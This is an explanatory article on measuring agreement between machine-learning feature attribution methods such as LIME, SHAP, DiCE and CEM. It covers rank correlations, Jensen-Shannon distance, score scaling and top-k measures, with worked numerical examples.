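# Comparing feature attributions by rank correlation and by Jensen-Shannon distance

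## What feature attributions are and why comparing them needs a measure

A feature attribution is a list of scores that indicate how much each input, or feature, of a machine-learning model contributed to one prediction. Explanation methods, the procedures that produce these lists, are needed for models such as neural networks, whose calculations are too complex for anyone to read the reasons for a prediction directly from them. Dozens of these methods exist, and two of them often return different lists for the same prediction of the same model, so people need a measure of how much the lists differ. Rank correlation compares the order in which two lists put the features, while the Jensen-Shannon distance compares how the lists divide importance among them.

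The organisers of an online course might train a model to estimate each student's probability of failing from their activity. For one student the model outputs 0.80, against an average output of 0.40 over the whole class. An attribution for this prediction (the numbers are invented) might give +0.20 to the small number of quizzes she attempted, +0.12 to her delay in watching the lectures, +0.10 to her small number of study sessions and −0.02 to the regularity of her study hours. The sign of each score shows whether the feature raised (+) or lowered (−) the predicted risk.

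This student's record is an instance, and the list is a local explanation because it concerns a single instance. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over many instances, and people often build one by averaging local scores. The two can differ a good deal. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a feature that is very important overall may matter little in a particular case, and vice versa.

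The score for late viewing describes how the model arrived at 0.80. It does not show that the student would pass if she watched the lectures on time. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference. Interpreting those associations as causal effects requires further assumptions, which studies rarely state and data satisfy even less often.

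### What the scores of five methods mean

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, approximates the model near one instance with a much simpler one. It generates many altered copies of the student's record, runs the original model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the scores. In the original design, the user also limits the number of features, so every feature left out scores exactly zero. The scores are only as good as the local fit, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear model if the original is strongly curved even close to the instance.

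SHAP instead divides the gap between the average prediction and this one among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose the course model had only two features, quizzes and delay. The expected prediction is the average, 0.40, when neither is known, 0.60 when only the quizzes are known, 0.50 when only the delay is known, and 0.80 when both are known. The quizzes add 0.20 if they come first and 0.30 if they come after the delay, so their score is the mean, 0.25. The delay adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its score is 0.15. The two scores sum to 0.40, the gap between this student's prediction and the average.

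With more features, the same rule averages over every possible ordering. Four features have 24 orderings and twenty have more than two quintillion, so in practice software estimates the scores. KernelSHAP estimates them with a weighted linear regression on records in which some features keep their values and others take values from the data. PermutationSHAP estimates them by going through an ordering of the features forwards and then backwards, and measures what each one adds. LIME also fits a weighted linear model, but its weights differ from KernelSHAP's. Lundberg and Lee derived KernelSHAP's weights so that the regression returns Shapley values, and they showed that LIME's weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, do not. LIME's coefficients therefore need not add up to the gap between the prediction and the average.

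"The SHAP value" can refer to more than one quantity. When the number of quizzes is known but the delay is not, the software has to fill in the delay, using values from either the whole class or only students with a similar number of quizzes. Sarpong and Commey note that the two choices agree in general only if the features are independent of one another, which study habits rarely are.

Counterfactual methods look for changes to the input that would alter the prediction. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that an income $10,000 higher would have secured the loan. The paper's method, DiCE, searches for a set of altered records that are close to the original but differ from one another, so that the applicant has several options. The software then turns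 this set into an attribution by scoring each feature by the fraction of altered records in which its value changed.

The software's documentation, InterpretML's *Estimating local and global feature importance scores using DiCE*, gives the example of a 37-year-old married salesman whom a model classifies as earning more than $50,000. Among ten altered records that bring him below that threshold, four change his education, four his marital status, three his age and three his working hours, so these features score 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Four other features score 0.1 each. The scores add up to 1.8 because one altered record can change several features. The same page averages scores over ten people to get a global score for each feature. Age has a global score of 0.53, but its individual scores range from 0.2 for a 48-year-old government employee to 1.0 for a 17-year-old.

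*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduces the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM). In its example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills identifies it as flu. The symptoms present are "pertinent positives", the ones whose absence matters are "pertinent negatives", and CEM looks for the smallest set of each. For a pertinent negative, it finds the smallest addition to the input that would change the predicted class.

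CEM outputs an altered input without importance scores, so researchers have to derive the scores themselves. In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) compared these five methods on models of student success in online courses. For CEM, they multiplied the size of the change in each feature by that feature's standard deviation. This was a reasonable choice on their part, but a different conversion would give different scores from the same CEM output.

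### Why these are different quantities

So a score of 0.3 could be a slope (LIME), a share of the gap between one prediction and the average (SHAP), the frequency of a change (DiCE) or the scaled size of a change (CEM). These differences in units matter less than differences in what the methods measure. Mothilal and Tan (2020) argue in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* that the methods track two kinds of importance, necessity and sufficiency. A feature value is necessary to the extent that changing it alone would change the prediction. It is sufficient to the extent that keeping it fixed preserves the prediction when other features change. In their analysis, counterfactual methods aim to measure necessity, while LIME and SHAP lean towards sufficiency.

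Their smallest example has two features between 0 and 1. The model outputs yes when 0.45 times the first plus 0.1 times the second is at least 0.5. When both features are 1, the sum is 0.55 and the output is yes. LIME and SHAP would give most of the importance to the first feature, whose coefficient is four and a half times as large. But lowering only the first feature to 0.88 changes the output to no (the sum is 0.496), and so does lowering only the second to 0.49 (0.499). If half of the altered records that DiCE found changed only the first feature and the other half only the second, each feature would score 0.5.

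The gap can be wide on real data as well. Mothilal and Tan ran the methods on German-Credit, a dataset of loan applicants with 20 features. Two features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average, the number of existing credits and the number of dependants, were DiCE's top two for 98% of the test cases. When they allowed only one of the top three LIME or SHAP features to change, they could overturn the prediction less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the features outside the top three almost always overturned it, but this is weaker evidence against LIME and SHAP than it seems, because it compares changing one feature with changing seventeen. The results also don't fit the framework neatly, since the top features of LIME and SHAP were mostly not sufficient either. With the top feature held fixed, overturning the prediction was about as easy as before.

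*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that the two kinds of importance scores, based on Shapley values and on counterfactual frequency, are equivalent when the counterfactuals meet certain conditions. Without those conditions, a SHAP list and a DiCE list may differ only because they measure different kinds of importance, with no mistake in either.

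### Why people compare methods

Data scientists commonly apply several methods to the same prediction. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 of 25 said they almost always do. Some comparisons help people choose a method. If two methods give nearly the same lists, the faster one is enough. Choosing it can save a lot of time, since Swamy and colleagues report that the counterfactual methods take about 30 minutes of computing per student.

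Comparing KernelSHAP with PermutationSHAP serves as a check, because both estimate the same quantity. A large difference between them would suggest that one of the estimates is poor or that something went wrong in the comparison. Swamy and her co-authors included both for this reason.

Comparing feature attributions matters most when it tests whether a conclusion depends on the choice of method. Mothilal and Tan examined a model with more than 200 features that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. DiCE ranked the triage measurements highest, LIME the patient's chief complaint, and SHAP the demographic features. An analyst who had used only SHAP might have warned of demographic bias, while one who had used only LIME might have reported that the model relies on the right features. Both conclusions would have depended partly on the explanation method. Similarly,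 in the course example, if one method ranks quizzes first and another ranks late lectures first, a teacher ought to know that before deciding how to help the student.

### Same order, or same proportions?

Two bar charts are enough to compare two attributions for one student and four features, but this quickly becomes impractical with more students and features. The models that Swamy and colleagues explained used 42 features per week, so one attribution for a ten-week course has 420 scores. Five methods form ten pairs, so 100 students give 1,000 pairs of lists to compare. Subtracting one list from the other doesn't work either, because the raw scores are in different units, as nearly all of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed remarked.

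It is also ambiguous what it means for two methods to agree, and looking at charts of their attributions tends to hide this. For the failing student, one method might assign 30% of the total importance to quizzes, 27% to delay, 23% to sessions and 20% to regularity, while another assigns 85% to quizzes, 10% to delay, 4% to sessions and 1% to regularity. Both methods rank the features in the same order, but a teacher who saw the first set of percentages would conclude that the student is struggling in all four areas, while a teacher who saw the second would conclude that she mainly needs to do the quizzes.

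If the right chart instead showed quizzes at 27%, delay at 30%, sessions at 20% and regularity at 23%, the order would no longer match, since different features would come first and last. The proportions would still be almost those of the left chart, and the teacher would probably act no differently. Whether two attributions agree on the order is therefore a separate question from whether they agree on the proportions. Differences in proportion are to be expected between methods. LIME with a limit on the number of features concentrates importance on a few of them, while DiCE's scores tend to spread over more features than those of LIME or SHAP, according to InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE*.

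Rank correlation measures how similarly two attributions order the features. It uses only each feature's place in the list, from most important to least, and ignores the sizes of the scores. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the orders are the same, −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other, and values around 0 mean they are unrelated. For the original pair of charts it is 1, however much taller the first bar on the right is. For the redrawn pair it is 0.6 by Spearman's version, the most familiar one.

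The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how differently two lists divide the total importance among features. It is 0 if every feature receives the same share in both lists and 1 if the lists have no important feature in common. It ignores rank, so two features that swap places at nearly equal scores barely change it. The distance is 0.51 for the original pair of charts and 0.05 for the redrawn pair. Unlike a high rank correlation, a high distance means disagreement. Swamy and colleagues used both measures in their study of student-success models.

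## Making the scores of different methods comparable

Both measures return a number for any two lists of the same length, even lists that shouldn't be compared. If KernelSHAP explained the student's probability of failing and LIME explained her probability of passing, the software would still calculate both measures without a warning. The first step is therefore to check the settings of the two methods, before adjusting any scores.

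### Do both methods explain the same thing?

The methods need to explain the same output of the model. SHAP scores for the probability of failing and the probability of passing have equal sizes and opposite signs, because whatever raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount. A mismatch is harder to spot when one method explains a probability and the other explains its log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of failing divided by the probability of passing). In the earlier two-feature example, quizzes scored 0.25 and delay 0.15, so quizzes had 62.5% of the importance. The same calculation on the log-odds of the four outputs gives quizzes 61%. The difference is small here, but it can grow for predictions near 0 or 1, where log-odds change much faster than probabilities.

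The lists must also cover the same features. If one attribution has a single score for quizzes and another has ten weekly scores, researchers must decide how to combine the ten before comparing the two. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about images and text, noting that scores for pixels and for larger patches are not directly comparable unless researchers state how one maps onto the other.

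The scores of some methods also depend on a baseline, or on background data that stands in for it. Against the whole class, this student's SHAP scores sum to +0.40. Against a background of failing students with an average output of, say, 0.85, they would sum to −0.05, so her features would, on balance, count as lowering her risk. Sarpong and Commey cite a more drastic case with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along the path from a baseline input to the real one. Changing the baseline from all zeros to the average input can reverse the sign of most features' scores. LIME and DiCE have no baseline in this sense. The nearest equivalents are the way LIME generates its altered records and the limits that the user sets on DiCE's search.

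Sarpong and Commey conclude from such cases that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path from the baseline to the input, a perturbation distribution (how they alter the input) and a value function (the rule for what the model outputs when some features are unknown). Otherwise the disagreement reflects those choices. Their example is KernelSHAP and plain gradients, which compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed.

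Taken literally, this principle rules out most of the comparisons people want to make. LIME and KernelSHAP weight their altered records differently by design, and DiCE has no value function, so no choice of settings would make them share everything. It seems right to require the same model, but a gap between LIME and DiCE is still evidence of how much a teacher's conclusion depends on the method. A sensible compromise is to match every setting that both methods have, so that any remaining disagreement comes from the methods themselves.

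For researchers who find a disagreement, Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol in four steps:

1. Verify that both methods use the same output and the same feature granularity.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything so far matches.

The third step can require a lot of computation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, a 2026 comparison of SHAP and LIME, reports two indicators that require less. For KernelSHAP, it checks whether the average output plus all the scores equals the prediction, and for LIME, it measures how well the linear model fits the altered records. The KernelSHAP check is weak evidence because software can force the scores to add up even when the individual estimates are poor.

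The survey also contains a ten-item reporting checklist, which Sarpong and Commey present as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Three items define the question: the model and its output, the features and any transformation of their scores, and the baseline. Four describe the method: the value function or perturbation distribution, the path or sampling design, the mathematical guarantees, and the approximation budget with its random seeds. The last three cover evidence: a check that the attribution depends on the model or its training data, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known failure modes that apply. Their one-paragraph example for a credit-risk model lists the probability of default as the output, 14 columns as the features and 1,000 training records as the background, with a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. The item on features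 is especially useful for comparing methods because it covers whether the scores are signed, absolute or normalised, which papers often leave vague.

### Signed or absolute scores

Most comparisons drop the signs of the scores. Swamy and colleagues took absolute values of the LIME and SHAP scores, and so did Mothilal and Tan. Dropping the signs makes sense because a share of importance cannot be negative, and DiCE's scores are frequencies, which have no sign to compare.

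Dropping the signs also changes the order of the features. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) ranks features by magnitude and gives the example of four scores, 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2. The second feature ranks first by magnitude but last if the signs are kept. The two orders have a Spearman correlation of −0.4, so two researchers could report very different agreement for the same scores if one keeps the signs and the other drops them.

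Absolute values hide disagreements about direction. The attribution for the failing student was +0.20 for quizzes, +0.12 for delay, +0.10 for sessions and −0.02 for regularity. Suppose a second method gave the same scores except −0.12 for delay. A teacher would conclude from the first list that late viewing raised the predicted risk, and from the second that it lowered it. But with absolute scores, the rank correlation is 1 and the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0, which is perfect agreement on both measures.

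In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found the same problem in a real experiment. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new attribution with the original. An attribution that depends on what the model has learned should change a great deal. For Integrated Gradients and the related gradient × input method, the Spearman correlation of the absolute scores stayed high, and the shape of a bird in one photograph remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers. The correlation of the signed scores dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply by the input, so much of the apparent agreement came from the photograph. Tabular data may behave differently, but a high correlation between absolute scores is not enough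 to show that two attributions reflect the same learned behaviour.

One remedy is to keep the signs in the ranking, which gives a correlation of 0.4 instead of 1 for the two student lists. But this ranking runs from the feature that raises the risk most to the one that lowers it most, with irrelevant features in between, so the correlation no longer measures agreement on importance. Comparing magnitudes first and signs separately is usually clearer. Schwarzschild and colleagues compare signs with two measures from Krishna and colleagues. Sign agreement is the fraction of the top *k* features that appear in both top-*k* lists with the same sign, and signed rank agreement also requires the same rank. With *k* = 3, both are 2/3 for the student, because only the sign of delay differs.

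A comparison of signs can't replace the comparison of magnitudes, though. *Statistics of High-Throughput Characterization of Microbial Interactions* (2022) tested several versions of Spearman's correlation on networks whose links are positive or negative. One test flipped signs until all the links had the same sign. The version for magnitudes did not detect the change, and the version for signs was uninformative because the signs no longer varied. A version that combined positive and negative links detected the change and still showed some similarity when enough links had kept their sign.

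The Jensen-Shannon distance can also account for signs if each feature gets two entries, one for raising the prediction and one for lowering it. The absolute score goes into the entry that applies, and the other is set to zero. For the two student lists, the distance then rises from 0 to 0.52, because 27% of the importance has opposite signs in the two lists. At least half of the entries are zeros, which the distance can handle, but they would create many ties in a ranking.

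LIME and SHAP scores can have opposite signs even when the methods agree. If LIME's score is a slope, the slope for quizzes should be negative, since attempting more quizzes lowers the risk. SHAP's score for this student is positive, since her small number of quizzes raised her risk. Multiplying LIME's slope by her value minus the average makes the signs comparable. With a slope of −0.02 per quiz, 3 quizzes attempted and a class average of 9, LIME's contribution is −0.02 × (3 − 9) = +0.12.

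### Scaling the scores

Rank correlation needs no scaling, because applying the same increasing transformation to every score in a list leaves the correlation unchanged. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) points this out for Spearman's version. Squaring the scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which are in the same order. But changing the units of a single feature can change the order. A slope of 0.01 per minute of video is 0.6 per hour, so a feature with a slope of 0.1 ranks above video time in minutes but below video time in hours. Features therefore need common units, such as standard deviations, before anyone ranks their slopes.

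The Jensen-Shannon distance is more demanding because it compares shares. A feature's share is its absolute score divided by the sum of all absolute scores:

share of feature *i* = |*a*ᵢ| / (|*a*₁| + |*a*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ|)

Multiplying every score by the same positive constant doesn't change the shares, because the numerator and denominator change by the same factor. Other transformations generally do change them. Squaring the three scores moves the shares from 50%, 30% and 20% to 66%, 24% and 11%, and the Jensen-Shannon distance between the original and new shares is 0.15.

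Min-max scaling, a common transformation, distorts the scores more. It subtracts the smallest score from every score and divides by the range, so the results run from 0 to 1. The scores (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) become (1, 0.33, 0), and dividing by their sum gives shares of (0.75, 0.25, 0). The least important feature's share falls from 0.2 to 0. The order is unchanged, so the rank correlation between the original and rescaled lists is 1, but their Jensen-Shannon distance is about 0.35.

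Researchers would normally scale both lists the same way, and the error can then go in the opposite direction. Suppose one method returns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and another (0.75, 0.25, 0). Min-max scaling turns both into (1, 0.33, 0), so their Jensen-Shannon distance falls from 0.35 to 0. The effect also depends on whether the list contains an irrelevant feature with a score of exactly zero. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) keeps its shares because the minimum subtracted is zero. Min-max scaling makes no sense for signed scores, because it gives the most negative feature an importance of zero.

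Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores avoids these problems and is the best default. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* compares the magnitudes of SHAP and LIME only in this form, because its SHAP values are in units of probability and its LIME coefficients are per standard deviation. Dividing by the largest absolute score is equally safe if division by the sum follows, because the maximum is a positive constant and cancels. For example, the scores (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) become (1, 0.6, 0.4), and dividing these by their sum, 2, restores the original shares.

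It would help if researchers reported which of these they used. Swamy and colleagues report scaling the scores to the interval from 0 to 1, which could mean min-max scaling or division by the maximum. For LIME, the two give the same result whenever some feature scores zero. For the other methods, the difference is probably small, because the smallest of several hundred absolute scores is likely to be close to zero. With only ten features, it could be large.

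*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) also normalises absolute LIME and SHAP scores to between 0 and 1, then sums their absolute differences from its own attribution. LIME's errors range from 1.39 to 5.13 across the datasets. If each method's scores were instead expressed as shares that add up to 1, the error could never exceed 2, so these errors depend partly on the scaling and on the number of features.

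However, shares discard the overall size of the scores. A student whose prediction is very close to average might have SHAP scores of 0.005, 0.003 and 0.002, which give the same shares as scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When scores are this tiny, small estimation errors can change the shares a lot. Keeping the raw scores next to the shares makes such cases easy to find.

### Turning counterfactuals into scores

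Counterfactual methods produce altered records, which must be converted to feature scores before any of this scaling. With DiCE, a feature's score is the fraction of altered records in which it changes, so the score depends on how many records the user requests. With one record, every score is 0 or 1, and with four, only five values are possible, so many features tie. Mothilal and Tan therefore average the fraction over several set sizes, typically from 1 to 8. The score ignores the size of the change, so one extra quiz counts as much as ten.

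The search settings also affect the result. On the German-Credit data, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between DiCE's average scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 at every set size and could turn negative as the sets grew. Mothilal and Tan also tried an older counterfactual method that doesn't require the altered records to differ from one another. Its scores correlated better with those of LIME and SHAP than with DiCE's, so two counterfactual methods can agree less with each other than a counterfactual method does with an attribution method. A comparison that includes DiCE should state the number of altered records and the diversity setting.

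For CEM, even the order of the features depends on how changes in the input are converted to scores. Suppose the altered input changes two features by 0.2 each, and their standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying each change by the standard deviation, as Swamy and colleagues did, gives 0.02 and 0.06, so the second feature ranks higher. Dividing by it, which expresses each change in standard deviations, gives 2 and 0.67, so the first feature ranks higher. Both conversions are defensible, and rescaling the scores afterwards can't remove the difference.

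### Combining scores over time

Researchers can compare the weekly scores of the course data directly or combine them into one score per feature. If every feature has the same number of weeks, summing and averaging give each feature the same share of the total, because the average is the sum divided by a constant. The shares differ when some features occur only once. Suppose quizzes score 0.02 in each of ten weeks and an entrance test scores 0.05. Quizzes rank above the test by sum (0.20 against 0.05) but below it by average (0.02 against 0.05). The sum is the natural choice for SHAP because it preserves the total.

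Signs also matter when adding a feature's scores across weeks. Scores of +0.03 in one week and −0.03 in the next give 0 if the researcher adds them before taking the absolute value, and 0.06 if the researcher takes the absolute values first. The first result is the net effect on the prediction, while the second shows how much the model used the feature. For DiCE, a sum counts an altered record three times if it changes quizzes in three different weeks. Counting each record once if it changes quizzes in any week avoids this.

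Adding up each feature's absolute scores across weeks can make two methods look much more alike. If LIME assigns all importance to quizzes in week 9 and SHAP assigns it all to quizzes in week 10, the Jensen-Shannon distance is 1 for the weekly scores and 0 for the combined ones. Combining scores this way can never increase the distance, because it only merges shares of the total importance, but the rank correlation can rise or fall. Swamy and colleagues compared the weekly scores. In the course they examined most closely, LIME assigned all importance to the second half, while CEM also gave importance to features from the first weeks, so part of the distance between them may come from the weeks they emphasise rather than the features.

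## Comparing the order of the features with rank correlation

Rank correlation first replaces each feature's score with its rank by absolute value: 1 for the largest, 2 for the next, and so on. Two common coefficients are Charles Spearman's ρ (rho), published in 1904, and Maurice Kendall's τ (tau), published in 1938. The formulas below assume that no two features in a list have the same score.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

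Spearman's coefficient uses the difference *d* between the two ranks of each feature. For *n* features,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose the course model has a fifth feature, the number of forum posts, and one method ranks the features in the order quizzes, delay, sessions, regularity, posts. A second method gives the same order but with quizzes and delay swapped. The ranks of these two features each differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks is also 0.9.

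Kendall's coefficient uses pairs of features. A pair is concordant if both methods agree on which of the two features is more important, and discordant if they don't. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Five features form ten pairs, and only the pair of quizzes and delay is discordant, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The number of discordant pairs is also the number of swaps of neighbouring features needed to turn one list into the other.

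A τ of 0.8 in one paper may therefore mean the same agreement as a ρ of 0.9 in another. The two have no fixed conversion, because ρ squares the differences in rank and so penalises one long move more than several short ones. If the second method moves forum posts from last place to first and leaves the rest in order, four pairs are discordant, τ is 0.2 and ρ is 0. If it instead reverses the first three features and swaps the last two, τ is still 0.2 because four pairs are again discordant, but ρ is 0.5. This difference matters for attributions because one method can easily miss a feature that another ranks first.

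Neither formula accounts for where in the list a change happens. If the second method had swapped regularity and posts, the two least important features, the results would still be 0.9 and 0.8. A teacher would care much more about the swap at the top, which changes the first thing she might discuss with the student. Mitra and Gilpin (2023) object to Spearman's measure for this reason in *A novel post-hoc explanation comparison metric and applications*. Their alternative multiplies each difference by a weight that falls steadily from the first place to the last. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, it gives 0.775 for a swap at the top of five features and 0.925 for one at the bottom. Their measure is also flawed, because the result can depend on which list is used to number the features. If one method moves the third of five features to first place, the measure is 0.575 with one numbering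 and 0.625 with the other.

### Why long lists are a problem

Treating all places in the ranking equally is a minor problem with five features, but with the 420 weekly scores of a ten-week course, it can make the coefficient almost useless for judging agreement on the important features.

Suppose two methods rank the ten most important features identically, but the other 410 are in random order. Those 410 features have scores close to zero, so small estimation errors are enough to shuffle them. Their squared rank differences average about 28,000, while those of the top ten are zero. The expected ρ is 0.07, which looks like no agreement. Now suppose the methods put the top ten in opposite orders but agree on the remaining 410. The squared differences add up to only 330, while the denominator of the formula is about 74 million, so ρ is 0.99997. Kendall's τ has the same problem, with an expected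 value of 0.05 in the first case and a value of 0.999 in the second.

The size of the effect depends on the proportion of unimportant features. If two methods agree on the order of all but the bottom *m* of *n* features, and those *m* are in random order, the expected ρ is close to 1 − (*m*/*n*)³. For a model with 20 features, such as those for the German-Credit data, agreement on only the top five gives an expected ρ of 0.58. That isn't close to zero, but it is still low for two methods that agree on every feature a user is likely to read.

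Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, found the same pattern in a ranking of about four million Wikipedia pages. He scored the pages by several measures of importance, including the number of links to each page and PageRank, which also accounts for the importance of the linking pages. The top 20 pages by these two measures were nearly the same, yet τ was only 0.75. Among pages with only one or two incoming links, τ fell to 0.31, so much of the disagreement came from pages at the bottom. τ could also be high when the top pages differed. A measure called closeness put obscure, almost isolated pages at the top, yet it had a τ of 0.92 with a related measure whose top 20 started with the United States and the United Kingdom.

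Attributions are much shorter than this, but they also often consist of a few large scores and many tiny ones. In the study by Swamy and colleagues, a low rank correlation could therefore come mostly from features with tiny scores, which no teacher would look at.

### What practitioners count as disagreement

This is a weakness only if users care more about the top of the list. Krishna and colleagues (2022; journal version 2024) asked users about this in 30-minute interviews with 25 data scientists. They recruited by emailing explainability groups and mailing lists at three American technology and finance companies, so the participants already used these methods in their daily work. Twenty-one of the 25 said they had often run into disagreements between methods.

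The same number called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Eighteen also counted a different order among those features as disagreement, and 16 counted a different order between particular features they were interested in. One of them often checked whether salary mattered more than credit score in loan decisions, and two explanations that ranked these features in opposite orders contradicted each other on that question. Because the raw scores are in different units, they relied on the top features, their order and their direction, which they expected any two methods to have in common.

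Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, four of which use only the top *k* features by absolute score. Two of those four, sign agreement and signed rank agreement, were described earlier. The other two are feature agreement, which is the fraction of the top *k* features that the two lists share, and rank agreement, which counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists.

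Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) and pairwise rank agreement compare the order of a set of features that the user chooses. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that are in the same order in both attributions. Without ties, Kendall's τ equals twice this fraction minus 1, so the two measures differ only in scale. Pairwise rank agreement makes agreement look better, because two unrelated lists have about half of their pairs in the same order and so score about 0.5, while their τ is about 0.

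### Comparing only the features that matter

The simplest remedy for long lists is to compare only the top *k* features. In the example with 420 features, feature agreement for the top ten is 1 however the other 410 are arranged. Feature agreement ignores order, so it is also 1 when the top ten are reversed, while rank agreement falls to 0.

Rank agreement can be far too strict. Suppose a second method puts a new feature first, so that nine of the original top ten each move down one place and the tenth drops out. The lists share nine features in the same relative order, but their rank agreement is 0 because none of the nine has kept its exact rank. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version, weighted rank agreement, in which a shared feature contributes 1 minus its rank difference divided by *k*. This gives 0.81 for the same example, which seems a much better description. However,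 the weights depend on how far a feature has moved and not on its importance, so a swap at the top of the list lowers the score no more than a swap further down.

All of these measures have a sharp cutoff. If the tenth and eleventh features have almost equal scores, a tiny change in either score can push the tenth feature out of the top ten. The choice of *k* also matters, particularly for models with few features. With seven features and *k* = 5, any two lists share at least three of their top five, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. It makes sense to choose *k* based on the number of features users will see, before looking at the results, and to report results for at least one other value of *k*.

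Another option is to calculate ρ on only the most important features. Two lists may have different top tens, so Krishna and colleagues take every feature that appears in either one and rank these again. This keeps more information about order than counting exact matches does, but the number of features varies from one student to the next. ρ can also be negative just because the top features differ. If two methods have no top-five features in common, but each ranks the other's five in the same order as the other does, ρ for the ten features is −0.52. Someone who expected unrelated lists to score around 0 could misread this as meaning that the methods rank the features in opposite orders.

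The comparison can also be limited to a chosen set of features. A teacher could choose those she can influence and leave out the student's age. She then learns nothing about the features outside the set, even if one of them is the most important in both lists. Very small sets also make the coefficient coarse, so with three features ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The analyst has to choose the set before seeing the attributions, because otherwise she could make two methods seem to agree or disagree almost at will.

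### Giving the top of the list more weight

Weighted coefficients keep all the features but give less weight to those further down the ranking. The version of Spearman's coefficient that Iman and Conover studied replaces each rank with a Savage score, which is 1/*i* + 1/(*i* + 1) + … + 1/*n* for the feature in place *i* of *n*. The five features have Savage scores of 2.28, 1.28, 0.78, 0.45 and 0.20, so the first two are 1 apart and the last two only 0.25 apart. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.63 if the top two features swap places and 0.98 if the bottom two do.

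Vigna weights Kendall's τ instead. Each pair of features gets the weight 1/*r* + 1/*s*, where *r* and *s* are the ranks of the two features, and the coefficient is

weighted τ = (weight of concordant pairs − weight of discordant pairs) / weight of all pairs

With five features, the ten pairs have a total weight of 9.13. The top pair weighs 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, so swapping it gives a correlation of (7.63 − 1.5)/9.13 = 0.67. The bottom pair weighs 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45, and swapping it gives 0.90. Since the two lists rank the features differently, the final value is the average of two calculations, one using the ranks from each list. Vigna adds the two weights because multiplying them would make a swap between the first feature and the last barely lower the correlation.

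His Wikipedia results then looked much more like the lists of top pages. The coefficient for incoming links and PageRank rose from 0.75 to 0.95, and the one for closeness and the related measure fell from 0.92 to 0.28. He still found the value of 0.65 between closeness and PageRank "suspiciously high". He admits that the comparison with the top 20 is informal evidence, because there is no independent measure of how similar two such rankings are.

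Weighting requires choosing how quickly the weights fall, and this choice can determine the result. When Vigna used logarithmic weights, which fall very slowly, the coefficients were almost the same as the unweighted ones. With weights that fall with the square of the rank, incoming links and PageRank had a correlation of 1.00 and the differences between the sensible measures disappeared. The linear weights of Mitra and Gilpin barely emphasize the top of a long list. With 420 features, the first place has a weight of 420 and the tenth 411, so their measure is still about 0.999 when the top ten are reversed.

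There are many other versions. AP correlation, by Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, calculates for each feature in one list the fraction of the features above it that are also above it in the other list. Swapping the top two of five features gives 0.5, and swapping the bottom two gives 0.875. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) lists several more versions, including a symmetric weighted ρ by Costa and Soares and a generalised Kendall distance by Kumar and Vassilvitskii. If a paper reports only a "weighted rank correlation", readers can't tell which version it used.

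The weights can also come from the scores. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) did this in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* to group similar attributions. They convert the absolute scores to importance shares and weight each feature by the product of its shares in the two attributions. Their Kendall distance adds up the product of the two features' weights for every discordant pair, and their Spearman distance adds up each squared rank difference times the feature's weight. This avoids an arbitrary rule for how weight falls with rank, and a swap between two features with tiny shares adds almost nothing to the distance.

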